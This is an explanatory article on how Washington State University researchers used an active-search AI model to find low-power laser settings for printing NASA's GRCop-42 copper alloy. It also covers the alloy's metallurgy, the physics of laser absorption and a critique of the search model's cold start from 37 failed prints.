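# How Washington State University Used AI to Find Low-Power Settings for 3D Printing NASA's GRCop-42 Alloy

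## The announcement, the alloy and the two kinds of metal printer

GRCop-42 is a copper alloy that NASA developed for the walls of rocket combustion chambers. It conducts heat well and stays strong when hot, and engine makers already 3D-print it. In 2026 a team at Washington State University reported settings for printing it with less laser power than most groups use. The university's materials scientists had tried 37 combinations of printer settings, and every print had failed. The team then had an AI program choose the next combinations, with a limit of 40 experiments, and found six that worked, including one at 500 watts.

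*Discovery of Feasible 3D Printing Configurations for Metal Alloys* (Fadhel, Zuckschwerdt and colleagues, 2026) first appeared as a preprint in January. It then appeared on 14 March in the proceedings of the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in a track for deployed applications of AI, and won the conference's Innovative Deployed Application Award. Washington State University publicized the result on 24 August in a press release, *Researchers use AI to ‘democratize’ 3D printing of crucial metal alloy* (2026), which describes no experiments beyond those in the paper.

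Three of the six authors are computer scientists: Azza Fadhel, a PhD student and the first author; Jana Doppa, the professor who led the research; and Aryan Deshwal of the University of Minnesota. The other three, Nathaniel Zuckschwerdt, Susmita Bose and Amit Bandyopadhyay, belong to Washington State's School of Mechanical and Materials Engineering, which produced the 37 failures. Those had taken several months, and the search with the AI program took three months.

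In this work, a configuration is a set of values, one for each of the five printer settings that the team varied at a fixed laser power. A configuration is feasible if the team judged its print a success.

### The alloy

GRCop stands for Glenn Research Copper, after NASA's Glenn Research Center in Cleveland. The digits in GRCop-42 show how much chromium and niobium it contains. Of every hundred atoms, about four are chromium, two are niobium and the rest are copper. By weight, the alloy is 3.1 to 3.4 percent chromium and 2.7 to 3 percent niobium, according to Minneci, Lass and colleagues (2020), in *Copper-based alloys for structural high-heat-flux applications*.

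Chromium and niobium hardly dissolve in solid copper, but they combine readily with each other. As the molten alloy freezes, they form small, hard particles of Cr2Nb, a compound with two chromium atoms for every niobium atom. The metal around the particles is nearly pure copper, which explains the alloy's good conductivity, since foreign atoms dissolved in copper would scatter the electrons that carry heat. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Thermophysical properties of additively manufactured (AM) GRCop-42 and GRCop-84*, dissolved the copper out of printed samples with nitric acid and weighed what was left. In GRCop-42, the residue averaged 6.6 percent of the sample's original weight. Most of it was Cr2Nb, and most of the particles were less than a micrometer across.

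The particles also give the alloy its strength. A metal bends permanently when line-shaped faults in its crystal structure, called dislocations, slide through it. Felicioni, Cantu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Precipitate evolution and strengthening mechanisms in L-PBF GRCop-42 under thermal aging* that dislocations cannot cut through the Cr2Nb particles because Cr2Nb is so much harder than copper. The dislocations have to bow around each particle, which takes more force. Because the particles coarsen only slowly in hot solid metal, the alloy keeps much of this strength at high temperature.

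All of this depends on freezing the metal fast. David Ellis, the NASA engineer who has worked on these alloys since the late 1980s, says in ASME's *3D-Printed Copper Alloy Can Withstand 6,000 °F* that the melt has to cool by more than 10,000 degrees per second, or the particles can grow as large as a centimeter. Ordinary casting is far too slow, so manufacturers break the molten alloy into droplets with a jet of gas, and the droplets freeze into powder. They used to turn that powder into solid metal by extruding it, or by squeezing it at high temperature and pressure (hot isostatic pressing). Laser printing suits the alloy because a laser melts only a tiny spot of powder at a time, and the spot freezes quickly. Chen and colleagues put the cooling rate at 10,000 to a million degrees per second for one of the two processes described below.

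### Why a chamber wall needs both properties

The first alloy in the family was GRCop-84, which has twice as much chromium and niobium as GRCop-42. Ellis began developing it as a graduate student during the space shuttle era. Ellis told NASA that the liners of the shuttle's main combustion chambers typically lasted one to five missions at the time. The goal was 100 missions between services, and NASA's research indicated that GRCop-84 would easily meet it. GRCop-84 never flew on the shuttle. Minneci and colleagues write that too much time and money had already gone into NARloy-Z, the existing liner alloy of copper, silver and zirconium, which stayed in use until the last launch in 2011.

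GRCop-42 came out of work on a different sort of engine, the expander cycle, in which the fuel picks up heat from the chamber wall and that heat drives the pumps. A wall that conducts heat better makes the engine more efficient, so the Glenn researchers halved the chromium and niobium in GRCop-84, giving up some mechanical performance for higher conductivity. Ellis describes this trade-off in *Conductivity of GRCop-42 Alloy Enhanced*.

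Conductivity matters in other rocket engines too, because the wall is thin and the heat is intense. In *Thermophysical Properties*, Raj describes a liner in a hydrogen-fueled engine as 1 millimeter of metal with a flame at about 3,600 kelvin (some 3,300 °C) on one side and liquid hydrogen at 20 kelvin on the other. The hydrogen cools the liner by flowing through channels in it before burning, which is called regenerative cooling. Minneci and colleagues report that 114 to 164 megawatts passed through each square meter of wall at the narrowest point of the shuttle's engine, compared with a limit of roughly 1 megawatt per square meter for the fuel cladding in a nuclear fission reactor.

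A simple formula shows what conductivity buys. When heat flows steadily through a flat wall, the temperature difference between its two faces is

ΔT = q × t / k

where q is the heat flow per square meter, t the thickness of the wall and k the thermal conductivity of the metal. The table applies it to a 1-millimeter wall and a round 100 megawatts per square meter, using the room-temperature conductivities that Ellis reports.

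| Metal | Conductivity (W/m·K) | Temperature difference across the wall (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure copper | 396 | 253 |
| GRCop-42 | 344 | 291 |
| NARloy-Z | 296 | 338 |
| GRCop-84 | 280 | 357 |

With the same temperature on the coolant side, a GRCop-42 wall would be about 65 degrees cooler on its hot face than a GRCop-84 wall. This figure is rough, because conductivity changes with temperature and the heat flow in a real engine depends on how hot the wall gets. But GRCop-42 should still run cooler, since Ellis found that it conducts heat better than GRCop-84 up to 1,000 °C. The hot face of a typical liner runs at 400 to 700 °C, so 65 degrees is a useful margin.

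Pure copper would run even cooler, but it isn't strong enough. According to Chen and colleagues, when the engine fires, the cool, stiff jacket around the liner keeps the hot copper from expanding, and the resulting stress is often enough to deform the metal permanently. The liner cools when the engine shuts down, and the next firing repeats the cycle. Local strains can exceed 1 percent each time. Damage from a fairly small number of these high-strain cycles, called low-cycle fatigue, is one of the main reasons liners fail. Propellant pressure inside the channels adds to the load.

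Although GRCop-42 has half as much of the alloying elements as GRCop-84, Ellis reports that it is almost as strong up to 800 °C. Its low-cycle-fatigue life is about half that of GRCop-84 and roughly the same as NARloy-Z's. It is also somewhat less resistant to creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under a constant load. The stress it can bear for 15 hours at 500 °C is about a quarter lower than GRCop-84's.

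It is less clear how much conductivity engineers gain in return. GRCop-42 conducts heat 23 percent better than GRCop-84 according to Ellis's figures. Chen and colleagues say about 15 percent, and Felicioni and colleagues give 5 to 8 percent for metal made by conventional methods. Chen and colleagues probably have the best numbers here for printed GRCop-42, because they tested eight blocks that six companies had made on their own machines. The curve they fitted to the averages gives about 329 W/m·K at room temperature and 297 at 700 °C, and the blocks differed from the mean by no more than about 4 percent.

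### Two ways to print it

Both of the main laser processes start from metal powder. They differ in how the powder gets to the laser.

In laser powder bed fusion (L-PBF), software cuts a 3D model of the part into thin slices. The machine spreads a layer of powder (40 to 60 micrometers thick for Chen and colleagues' GRCop-42 blocks) over a flat plate. A laser traces the shape of the first slice, melting the powder along its path, and the metal solidifies behind it. The machine spreads another layer on top, and the laser traces the next slice, fusing it to the one below. This repeats, often thousands of times, until the part is complete. The laser spot can be very small (80 micrometers wide in Felicioni and colleagues' printer), so the process can make fine details.

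Rocket engineers want that detail for the cooling channels. With L-PBF they can print a liner with the channels inside it, whereas the shuttle's builders had to mill grooves into the copper and then close them with a separate shell. NASA began printing GRCop-84 this way in 2014 and later moved to GRCop-42. In 2019, Gradl, Protz and colleagues reported in *GRCop-42 Development and Hot-fire Testing Using Additive Manufacturing Powder Bed Fusion* that the newer alloy conducts heat better, builds faster and has a simpler powder supply. They had printed several demonstration chambers and were hot-fire testing more units, which means burning propellant in them on a test stand. In March 2023 Relativity Space, a private company, launched its Terran 1 test rocket with nine printed engines made of the alloy.

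Directed energy deposition (DED) builds parts without a powder bed. A laser melts a small pool on the surface of a solid piece of metal, and a nozzle blows powder into the pool. Some machines feed in wire instead. As the laser and nozzle move on, the pool freezes into a raised line. The machine lays lines side by side to make a layer, then stacks layers to make a part. The first layer has to go on solid metal, either a plate or an existing component.

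An L-PBF part has to fit inside the powder bed, and the bed has to hold much more powder than the part will use. In DED, the reach of the robot arm or gantry sets the size limit, and the machine feeds powder only where it is building, but the detail is coarser. Engineers therefore use DED for large parts, such as the rocket nozzle in Gradl (2023), which is 1.52 meters across and 1.78 meters high and has built-in cooling channels. They also use it to add one metal to another. Gradl, Protz and colleagues (2019), in *Progress in Additively Manufactured Copper-Alloy GRCop-84, GRCop-42, and Bimetallic Combustion Chambers*, describe printed GRCop-84 liners to which NASA added strong superalloy jackets by DED before hot-fire testing.

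Researchers knew well before the Washington State project that DED can also print GRCop-42. In *Investigation of Additive Manufactured GRCop-42 Alloy Developed by Directed Energy Deposition Methods*, Landes, Suresh and colleagues (2020) examined microscope images of DED samples and found that holes took up less than 0.1 percent of the area. They then applied hot isostatic pressing to a batch and pulled ten bars until they broke. The bars withstood an average of 297 megapascals when stretched along the printed layers and 284 when stretched across them. All the bars stretched across the layers broke between layers. Earlier L-PBF bars were stronger after similar pressing, at 339 to 356 megapascals. Landes and colleagues thought better printing parameters might improve the DED metal.

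These results are for test bars, but the eventual product is a thin wall. Demeneghi, Gradl and Hazeli (2022) warn in *Size Effects on Laser Powder Bed Fusion* that engineers cannot simply apply such values to thin walls, where pores and rough surfaces have a larger effect.

The lowest laser power that would work for DED was still an open question. Copper reflects most of the infrared light from common industrial lasers, and Fadhel and colleagues write that most groups printing GRCop-42 choose machines of 2,000 to 4,000 watts. That range describes DED better than L-PBF, where Felicioni and colleagues needed only 235 watts. Fadhel and colleagues estimate that more than 90 percent of the printers on the market run at 500 to 1,000 watts.

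### The team's machine

The Washington State printer belongs to that more common class. It is a commercial DED system made by FormAlloy, with five axes of motion and a 1,000-watt fiber laser. Argon fills the build chamber and typically keeps oxygen below 20 parts per million to limit oxidation of the hot metal. Two powder feeders allow the machine to deposit two metals in one build.

The team printed Inconel 718, a strong nickel alloy, onto stainless steel plates 2.5 millimeters thick, then printed GRCop-42 on top of it. The thickness of the Inconel was one of the five settings they varied. Both powders had particles of 15 to 53 micrometers, finer than the 45 to 105 micrometers that Landes and colleagues used for directed energy deposition and closer to the usual range for powder-bed printing.

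Rocket engineers know this pair of metals well, because the shuttle's copper liner sat inside a jacket of Inconel 718. NASA's printed chambers start with the copper alloy and add the superalloy around it, whereas the Washington State samples put the copper alloy on the nickel one. Fadhel and colleagues also have in mind thin coatings of GRCop-42 on the nickel alloys of existing jet engines, so that the engines can run hotter. At one point they write that NASA developed the alloy for jet engines, but that looks like a slip, since elsewhere in the paper they correctly say it was developed for rocket combustion chambers.

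The researchers wanted to print successfully below 900 watts, ideally between 500 and 700. They started at 950 watts, then moved down to 700, 600 and 500, with ten experiments allotted to each level.

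## Why a copper alloy is hard to melt with an infrared laser

Most metal printers, including the one at Washington State, use infrared lasers with a wavelength of about 1 micrometer. Copper reflects nearly all of that light, and the heat it absorbs spreads quickly into the surrounding metal. GRCop-42 has both problems because the metal around its Cr2Nb particles is almost pure copper.

### How much of the light copper absorbs

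Solid copper absorbs 4 to 5 percent of infrared laser light, according to Nordet, Gorny and colleagues (2022) in *Absorptivity measurements during laser powder bed fusion of pure copper*. A 1,000-watt laser aimed at a clean copper plate therefore delivers 40 to 50 watts of heat. The rest of the light is reflected, and some of it can travel back into the laser's optics and damage them. Powder absorbs more because light that bounces off one grain often hits another. Nordet and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of 32 percent for copper powder, while *Copper-graphene nanocomposite fabrication through LP-DED process* (2024) gives 15 percent. These numbers are for pure copper, but GRCop-42 should behave much the same.

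Liquid copper absorbs more infrared light than solid copper, so the metal suddenly takes in more heat once the laser melts its surface, and the molten pool may boil. If it boils hard enough, the vapor pushes the liquid aside and opens a deep, narrow cavity called a keyhole. Light that enters the keyhole bounces between the walls, which absorb some of it each time, so little escapes.

Nordet and colleagues measured how abrupt this change is, using a green laser rather than an infrared one. They melted tracks in pure copper inside a white-lined hollow sphere that collected the reflected light, then calculated how much the metal had absorbed. Solid copper absorbed about 45 percent of the green light, and molten copper about 20 percent. At 468 watts and a scan speed of half a meter per second, the laser made a shallow track about 50 micrometers deep, and the copper absorbed 16 to 20 percent of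 the light. At 780 watts, a keyhole formed, the track was 275 micrometers deep, and absorption reached 80 percent. Increasing the laser power by two thirds thus raised the heat entering the metal about sevenfold, from roughly 85 watts to 620.

Something similar happens in infrared light. In *Absorptivity scaling behaviour during laser powder bed fusion of copper alloys*, Patel, Deisenroth and colleagues (2026) tried 56 combinations of power, speed and beam width on an alloy that is more than 99.4 percent copper. Absorption leveled off at 77 percent on machined surfaces and 91 percent on printed ones. They attribute the high values to repeated reflections, which are more frequent on a rough printed surface, and to powder that the melt pool captures. Reflection is thus mainly an obstacle to starting the melt, and a laser that can open a keyhole overcomes it.

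### How fast the heat escapes

The speed at which heat spreads through a material depends on its thermal diffusivity,

α = k / (ρ × c)

where k is the conductivity, ρ the density and c the heat needed to warm one gram by one degree. Preis, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of laser power and deposition sequence on microstructure*, give about 80 mm²/s for GRCop-42 and 2.9 for Inconel 625, a nickel alloy related to the Inconel 718 under the Washington State prints.

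In a time t, heat travels a distance of roughly √(4αt). A laser moving at 1,200 millimeters per minute, which is within the range the Washington State team allowed, takes 0.05 seconds to cover 1 millimeter. In that time heat spreads this far:

- GRCop-42: √(4 × 80 × 0.05) = 4 mm
- Inconel 625: √(4 × 2.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.8 mm

Heat from a small spot spreads sideways and downwards, so if it travels five times as far, it has to warm well over 100 times as much metal.

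The melt pool also has to get fairly hot. Chen and colleagues calculated that the copper in GRCop-42 melts at about 1,040 °C but that the Cr2Nb does not fully dissolve until about 1,480 °C.

The metal underneath a layer affects how much power that layer needs. When Preis and colleagues printed GRCop-42 on Inconel at only 200 watts, the first layer stuck, but the layers above it, which had copper beneath them, did not fuse properly. *Laser powder-directed energy deposition of CuCrZr using increasing LEPF approach* (2025) describes the same problem with a copper-chromium-zirconium alloy on stainless steel. Low power produced good single tracks but not good blocks, because the metal cooled differently once the build rose away from the steel. Printing three layers at 200 watts and the rest at 1,000 solved the problem. In the Washington State prints, too, a thicker layer of Inconel should hold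 more heat in the copper above it.

### Why watts are not enough

Laser power, P, is the energy the laser emits each second. Whether the metal melts also depends on how tightly the machine focuses that energy and how quickly it moves on. Engineers use three further quantities:

- Power density = 4P / (πd²), where d is the diameter of the laser spot.
- Energy per length of track = P / v, where v is the scan speed.
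- Energy per volume = P / (v × h × l), where h is the hatch spacing (the distance between neighboring tracks) and l is the layer height.

The table compares two machines that researchers have used to print GRCop-42. The L-PBF figures come from *Understanding the Microstructure of Mixing in Inconel-GRCop-42 Interface* (2026) and are for the highest power and speed in that study. The DED figures come from Preis and colleagues.

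| | L-PBF | DED |
|---|---|---|
| Laser power | 220 W | 800 W |
| Spot diameter | 0.04 mm | 0.9 mm |
| Power density | 175 kW/mm² | 1.3 kW/mm² |
| Scan speed | 1,100 mm/s | 6.7 mm/s |
| Energy per length | 0.2 J/mm | 120 J/mm |

The L-PBF laser has about a quarter of the power, but its light is some 140 times as concentrated. A textbook formula for a steady beam on a large block of metal shows how much the spot size matters. The temperature at the center of the spot rises by

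ΔT = 2AP / (πkd)

where A is the fraction of the light that the metal absorbs. Take k as 300 W/m·K, about right for hot GRCop-42. If the surface absorbs 5 percent, like solid copper, the DED laser heats it by about 94 °C and the L-PBF laser by about 580 °C, and neither melts it. If it absorbs 32 percent, as powder can, the DED laser heats it by 600 °C, still too little, whereas the L-PBF figure of 3,700 °C is far beyond boiling.

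Real DED is less difficult than the estimate suggests, because the part is small and warms up as it grows, and the powder picks up heat on its way through the beam. Preis and colleagues printed blocks of GRCop-42 at 800 watts. But the estimate shows why DED usually needs more watts than L-PBF and can't easily rely on keyholes. According to Nordet and colleagues, infrared L-PBF of pure copper usually gets satisfactory results in the keyhole regime, at more than 20 kW/mm². Reaching that intensity with a 0.9-millimeter spot would take nearly 13,000 watts.

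Fadhel and colleagues do not give the size of their laser spot, so their power density is unknown. If the spot were 1 millimeter wide, 500 watts would be 0.6 kW/mm². Energy per length is easier to compare, and it isn't necessarily lower at lower power. The team's successful 500-watt setting had a scan speed of 250 millimeters per minute, which gives 120 J/mm, the same as Preis and colleagues used at 800 watts.

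Energy per volume, the figure most often quoted in the field, can mislead. Heating and melting a cubic millimeter of copper takes only about 6 joules. Chen and colleagues list 75 to 90 J/mm³ for blocks that commercial suppliers printed by L-PBF, so most of the energy did not go into melting the alloy. The settings in *Understanding the Microstructure of Mixing in Inconel-GRCop-42 Interface* work out to 145 to 1,100 J/mm³, yet every sample was porous. The paper attributes this to insufficient energy, but that cannot be the whole explanation if the commercial suppliers succeeded with less. The formula leaves out the spot size, the absorption and the time the heat has to escape, any of which could matter here.

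Fadhel and colleagues allowed scan speeds from 200 to 1,600 millimeters per minute and layer heights from 0.05 to 0.5 millimeters. Within those limits, the energy per volume can vary by a factor of 80, even with the laser fixed at 500 watts and the hatch spacing held constant.

### Too little heat and too much

*Preparation of GRCop-42 Cu Alloy by Laser-Directed Energy Deposition* (2025), from the Jiangsu Automation Research Institute in China, shows what happens when the laser power is below or above a good setting. The researchers printed the alloy at three powers and kept everything else the same. Density here means the share of the cross-section that was solid metal, and elongation is how far a bar stretched before it broke.

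| Laser power | Density | Tensile strength | Elongation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 W | 98.53% | 213 MPa | 4.0% |
| 2,000 W | 99.71% | 319 MPa | 25.4% |
| 2,500 W | 96.15% | 247 MPa | 22.3% |

At 1,500 watts, the pool was too shallow to melt into the layer below, which left flat gaps between layers, a defect called lack of fusion. At 2,500 watts, the layers fused, but the metal boiled, and the researchers think collapsing keyholes trapped gas as round pores. The 2,500-watt sample had more than twice as much empty space as the 1,500-watt one, yet it stretched more than five times as far. Density alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a print is sound, because a few gaps between layers do more harm than many scattered pores.

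Hot isostatic pressing can close some pores, but it did not fix the porous L-PBF samples described above. Their pores were probably connected to the surface, so the pressurized argon flowed into them instead of squeezing them shut.

Less than 1,500 watts can be enough. Preis and colleagues note that Suresh, Landes and their co-workers needed only 1,300 to 1,375 watts to print thin, nearly pore-free walls by DED. Heat has fewer paths out of a thin wall than out of a solid block, and the other settings also differed.

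Heat also affects the shape of the track. A melt that doesn't wet the metal below it forms balls, as water does on wax. Nordet and colleagues got broken rows of balls on powder whenever the laser was too weak to form a keyhole. The failed prints at Washington State looked somewhat similar. Some were bundles of long, thin pillars that fell apart during machining. Others had large beads on top that grew upwards into thicker columns.

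An operator who wants to correct such a fault can't adjust one setting in isolation:

- **Scan speed.** Halving the speed doubles the energy per millimeter, but it also doubles the powder per millimeter. The layer gets thicker, and the energy per gram of powder stays the same.
- **Powder feed.** More powder means less energy for each gram. Preis and colleagues fed 2 grams per minute at 800 watts, or 24,000 joules per gram. Melting a gram takes about 700, so roughly 3 percent of the laser's energy would have been enough if all of it had gone into the powder.
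- **Gas flow.** Argon carries the powder to the pool. A stronger flow makes the grains move faster, so they spend less time in the beam and may bounce off. A weak flow can deliver them unevenly.
- **Layer height.** This is how far the print head rises after each layer. If it rises by more than the metal has grown, the surface drops away from the point where the laser and powder meet. If it rises by less, the surface creeps up towards the nozzle.

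Fadhel and colleagues conclude that very high scan speeds and thinner layers than usual were the key to solid parts. That makes physical sense, because a fast laser gives heat less time to spread and a thin layer is easier to melt through. However, their successful 500-watt print doesn't fit this conclusion, because it used a slow scan speed.

### The usual remedies

The most common solution is a more powerful laser, like the 2,000-watt setting that worked best in the Chinese experiments. More power makes up for the reflected light and escaping heat, but it also sends more light back towards the machine, so the Chinese group tilted its laser head by 10 to 15 degrees to protect it. Nabil, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of absorptivity conditions for Inconel 625*, expect infrared lasers to remain the preferred choice for L-PBF, partly because manufacturers keep raising their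 power and improving beam shaping.

Another option is to use light that copper absorbs more readily. Cetin, Aydin and colleagues, in *Multi-Laser Powder Bed Fusion of Cu10Sn Using Low-Power 450nm Diode Lasers*, cite an increase in absorption from 5 to 65 percent when the laser is blue instead of infrared. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a blue laser for DED in *Directed energy deposition of pure copper using blue laser*. By July 2025, there were plans to bring Meltio's blue-laser printers to the defense industry, as Schwaar (2025) reported in *Phillips Bets on Blue-Laser DED from Meltio to Expand Defense Manufacturing*. Green lasers can be used for both powder bed fusion and DED, as researchers at the Fraunhofer institutes describe in *Copper Laser Additive Manufacturing Using New Blue and Green Lasers*.

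Changing the laser's color doesn't reduce heat conduction. Color also matters less once a keyhole has formed, since Patel and colleagues measured 77 to 91 percent absorption with infrared light, about what Nordet and colleagues found with green. DED probably has more to gain than L-PBF from a change of color, because its wide spot makes keyholes harder to form. Nabil and colleagues write that green lasers cost more to buy and run, and that blue ones are hard to focus and steer at the small spot sizes L-PBF needs. Focus should be less of a problem for DED.

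Manufacturers can also keep the infrared laser and treat the powder. Nordet and colleagues describe an experiment in which heating copper powder at 200 °C for two hours formed an oxide layer about 100 nanometers thick. The powder's absorption rose from 32 to 58 percent, and the printer needed 40 percent less energy to reach a similar density, though the parts were still no more than about 98 percent dense. In 2026, Javidrad and Koç reported better results with DED in *Production of CuCrZr parts via the IR laser powder directed energy deposition*. They treated copper-chromium-zirconium powder with both oxygen and nitrogen and made nearly fully dense parts without the extreme heat that can damage the optics and nozzle.

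Graphene, a form of carbon, works too. In *Copper-graphene nanocomposite fabrication through LP-DED process*, graphene raised absorption from 15 to about 60 percent. Tracks made from the coated powder were sound at 750 watts, while those made from pure copper were still defective at 950. But with more than 0.1 percent graphene, the metal absorbed so much light that keyhole pores appeared.

For a rocket chamber, the larger worry is the residue the treatment leaves in the metal. Nordet and colleagues mention parts made from carbon-coated copper powder that had only 39 percent of the electrical conductivity of standard copper. Thermal conductivity in copper largely follows electrical conductivity, so a similar loss would leave a GRCop-42 wall with little advantage.

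The Washington State team changed neither the laser nor the powder, which left only the printer settings to work with.

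## The 100 million settings and the model built from 37 failures

Fadhel and colleagues gave each of the five printer settings a range and a step size, based on what the machine could do and what their 3D-printing experts recommended.

| Setting | Range | Step | Number of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powder feed rate (revolutions per minute) | 0.01 to 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Gas flow (liters per minute) | 3 to 10 | 0.5 | 15 |
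| Inconel thickness (no unit given, probably mm) | 0 to 10 | 0.2 | 51 |
| Scan speed (mm per minute) | 200 to 1,600 | 50 | 29 |
| Layer height (mm) | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.01 | 46 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives

100 × 15 × 51 × 29 × 46 = 102,051,000

configurations. This is where Washington State University got the "more than 100 million options" in its press release. The same grid applies at 950, 700, 600 and 500 watts, so there are about 408 million combinations if laser power counts as a sixth setting.

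The program had fewer than that to choose from, because the team first ruled out configurations that broke known physical constraints. This is standard advice. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) recommends removing known impossibilities before the search begins and using a statistical model only for limits unknown in advance. Fadhel and colleagues don't say how many configurations they removed.

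### What the count measures

The total depends heavily on the step sizes, which have no effect on how hard GRCop-42 is to print. If the team had halved every step, the grid would have had 199 × 29 × 101 × 57 × 91 configurations, or about 3.02 billion. If it had doubled every step, there would have been about 3.6 million.

Many of the 102 million configurations are also nearly identical. Layer height changes in steps of 0.01 millimeters, less than the width of the smallest grains in the team's powder, so a print with 0.20-millimeter layers should come out much like one with 0.21-millimeter layers. The team doesn't seem to have kept strictly to the grid. The project's best-known result, the successful 500-watt configuration, isn't among the 102,051,000 because its feed rate of 0.075 falls between two of the listed values.

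Fadhel and colleagues measure the efficiency of their search against brute force, which means testing every configuration. Ten experiments cover about one ten-millionth of the grid. If the grid's steps were half the size, that fraction would be 30 times smaller for the same lab work. Brute force was never a real option, because printing the whole grid at a single laser power would cost about $51 billion at $500 per run, the low end of the paper's estimate.

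Random sampling is a more useful comparison because a lab could actually do it. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) finds that labs in which software chooses the experiments reach top results about six times faster on average than random sampling does, a gain that sounds much less impressive than one in ten million.

How often random sampling succeeds doesn't depend on the number of points in the grid. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, explain this for the settings that control how a neural network learns. A full grid grows exponentially with the number of settings, but often only a few matter much. Random trials are as efficient as if they varied only those few. If gas flow had no effect on these prints, dropping it would shrink the grid from 102 million points to 6.8 million, but a random choice would be just as likely to work.

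What matters is the share of configurations that work. The table shows some possible shares.

| Share that works | Working configurations on the team's grid | Average random tries to the first success | Chance that 37 random tries all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.2 million | 10 | 2% |
| 5% | 5.1 million | 20 | 15% |
| 1% | 1.0 million | 100 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 102,000 | 1,000 | 96% |

The share of the 100 million configurations that would work is unknown. According to the press release, the researchers knew it was very small, but the 37 failures can't establish that. If the engineers had chosen those configurations at random, the results would rule out a share above about 8 percent with 95 percent confidence, so 8 million configurations could still work. But the engineers presumably didn't choose at random. If they picked sensible values from across the ranges, 37 failures suggest an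 even lower share. If they kept to one corner of the grid, little can be inferred about the rest.

Most of the grid may have been unworkable from the start. With the hatching pattern held constant, the scan speed times the layer height, divided by the feed rate, gives how much layer the machine tries to build for each turn of the powder feeder. This ratio runs from 10 to 80,000 square millimeters per turn across the grid. In the six successful configurations it stays between about 660 and 1,000, even though their feed rates differ by a factor of 13 and their scan speeds by a factor of 6.

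That makes physical sense, because the powder has to fill each layer without overfilling it. Only about an eighth of the grid falls within this range. Six results are too few to establish its limits, and a configuration with the right amount of powder can still fail from too little heat. But a simple powder calculation could probably have ruled out most of the 102 million configurations before any printing. The team's own physical constraints may have already ruled out some of them.

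### How the model estimates the chance of success

To choose what to print, the program used estimates of how likely each configuration was to work. These came from a surrogate model, a fast statistical model that predicts the result of an experiment nobody has run. The team used a probabilistic form of k-nearest neighbors with k = 5, which predicts whether a configuration will work from the results of the five most similar configurations already tested.

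Fadhel and colleagues don't print the formula. They cite two works on active search, which means choosing experiments one after another so as to find as many successes as possible within a fixed budget. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, use the model without printing its formula either. The formula comes from the other work, by Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*. With weights included, it is

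p = (γ + Σ w·y) / (1 + Σ w)

Here p is the estimated probability of success, and the sums run over the tested neighbors. For each neighbor, y is 1 if the test succeeded and 0 if it failed, and w is the neighbor's weight. The constant γ (gamma) is a starting guess about how common success is. If a configuration has no tested neighbors, both sums are zero and p equals γ (Nguyen and Garnett, 2022, *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*).

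Garnett and colleagues set γ to 0.1 and gave every neighbor a weight of 1, though they note that the method also allows other weights. With their values, the formula gives:

| Tested neighbors | Calculation | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 / 1 | 0.10 |
| One, which failed | 0.1 / 2 | 0.05 |
| Five, all of which failed | 0.1 / 6 | 0.017 |
| Five, one of which succeeded | 1.1 / 6 | 0.18 |
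| Five, three of which succeeded | 3.1 / 6 | 0.52 |

Fadhel and colleagues don't report their γ or weights, so these numbers illustrate the formula and may not match the ones their program calculated.

The model is simple but can work well. Garnett and colleagues used it to search a network of 38,079 computer science papers, linked by citations, for papers from the machine learning conference NIPS. These made up 5 to 6 percent of the total. They gave the program one NIPS paper, then let it check 500 more, always choosing the paper with the highest estimated probability of being from NIPS. It found 167 NIPS papers on average, compared with about 29 expected from random choice.

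The printing problem differs from this test in two important ways. Garnett and colleagues used 50 neighbors rather than five, in a pool a few thousand times smaller than the Washington State team's grid. They also started from a known success, as did Jiang and colleagues and Nguyen and Garnett in their experiments, while the Washington State team had no successes to start from.

### Starting with nothing but failures

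When every known result is a failure, every y in the formula is zero, so the estimate reduces to

p = γ / (1 + Σ w)

No configuration can then score higher than γ. The scores measure only how close a configuration is to earlier failures, so the configurations furthest away rank highest, whatever the value of γ. The model can't identify which direction away from the failures is more promising.

Even this depends on details that Fadhel and colleagues leave out. Garnett and colleagues find the nearest neighbors among all candidates, tested or not, and then count only the tested ones. On the team's grid, with k = 5, a configuration's nearest neighbors would be one or two steps away. The 37 failures would lower the scores of fewer than about 200 configurations, and the other 102 million would all score γ.

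An ordinary nearest-neighbor classifier uses only tested examples as neighbors. If the team used one and weighted the neighbors equally, every untested configuration would have had five failed neighbors and tied at 0.017 until the first success, though the rule for choosing experiments might have broken the tie.

Weights that shrink with distance would solve this problem. If a nearby failure has a weight of 1 and a distant one 0.1, a configuration with five nearby failures scores 0.1 / 6 = 0.017, while one with five distant failures scores 0.1 / 1.5 = 0.067. The program would then move away from the failures. The team may well have used weights like these, or cut the grid down to a much smaller pool, but the paper mentions neither.

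An engineer can learn more from a failed print than the model can. Flat gaps between layers suggest too little heat and round pores suggest too much, but the model records a zero in both cases. Doppa acknowledges this difficulty in the press release, describing the feedback as "a binary success or failure signal". Fadhel adds that every result improved the model, even the failures. Each failure does identify another combination of settings to avoid, but it improves the model much less than a success does.

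Other researchers have had trouble starting this way. *Cold Start Active Learning Strategies in the Context of Imbalanced Classification* (2022) describes a "chicken and egg problem": when successes are rare, a random starting sample will probably contain only failures, so the first model is poor and leads to bad choices of what to sample next. Ascia, Raponi and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization*, warn that if the workable regions are small and irregular, a search may use up much of its budget finding the first workable point.

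A better model of the failures doesn't necessarily lead to a success sooner. *ActMOF* (2026) compares three ways of choosing experiments in a materials search where many attempts yield no product. Two use a classifier, trained on both failures and successes, to estimate the chance of getting any product, and the third uses no classifier. In 20 runs of each, all three took a median of 12.5 experiments to reach the first product. The material and the kind of classifier were different, so this result isn't conclusive for GRCop-42, but it is a reason to doubt that the 37 failures did much to speed up the first success.

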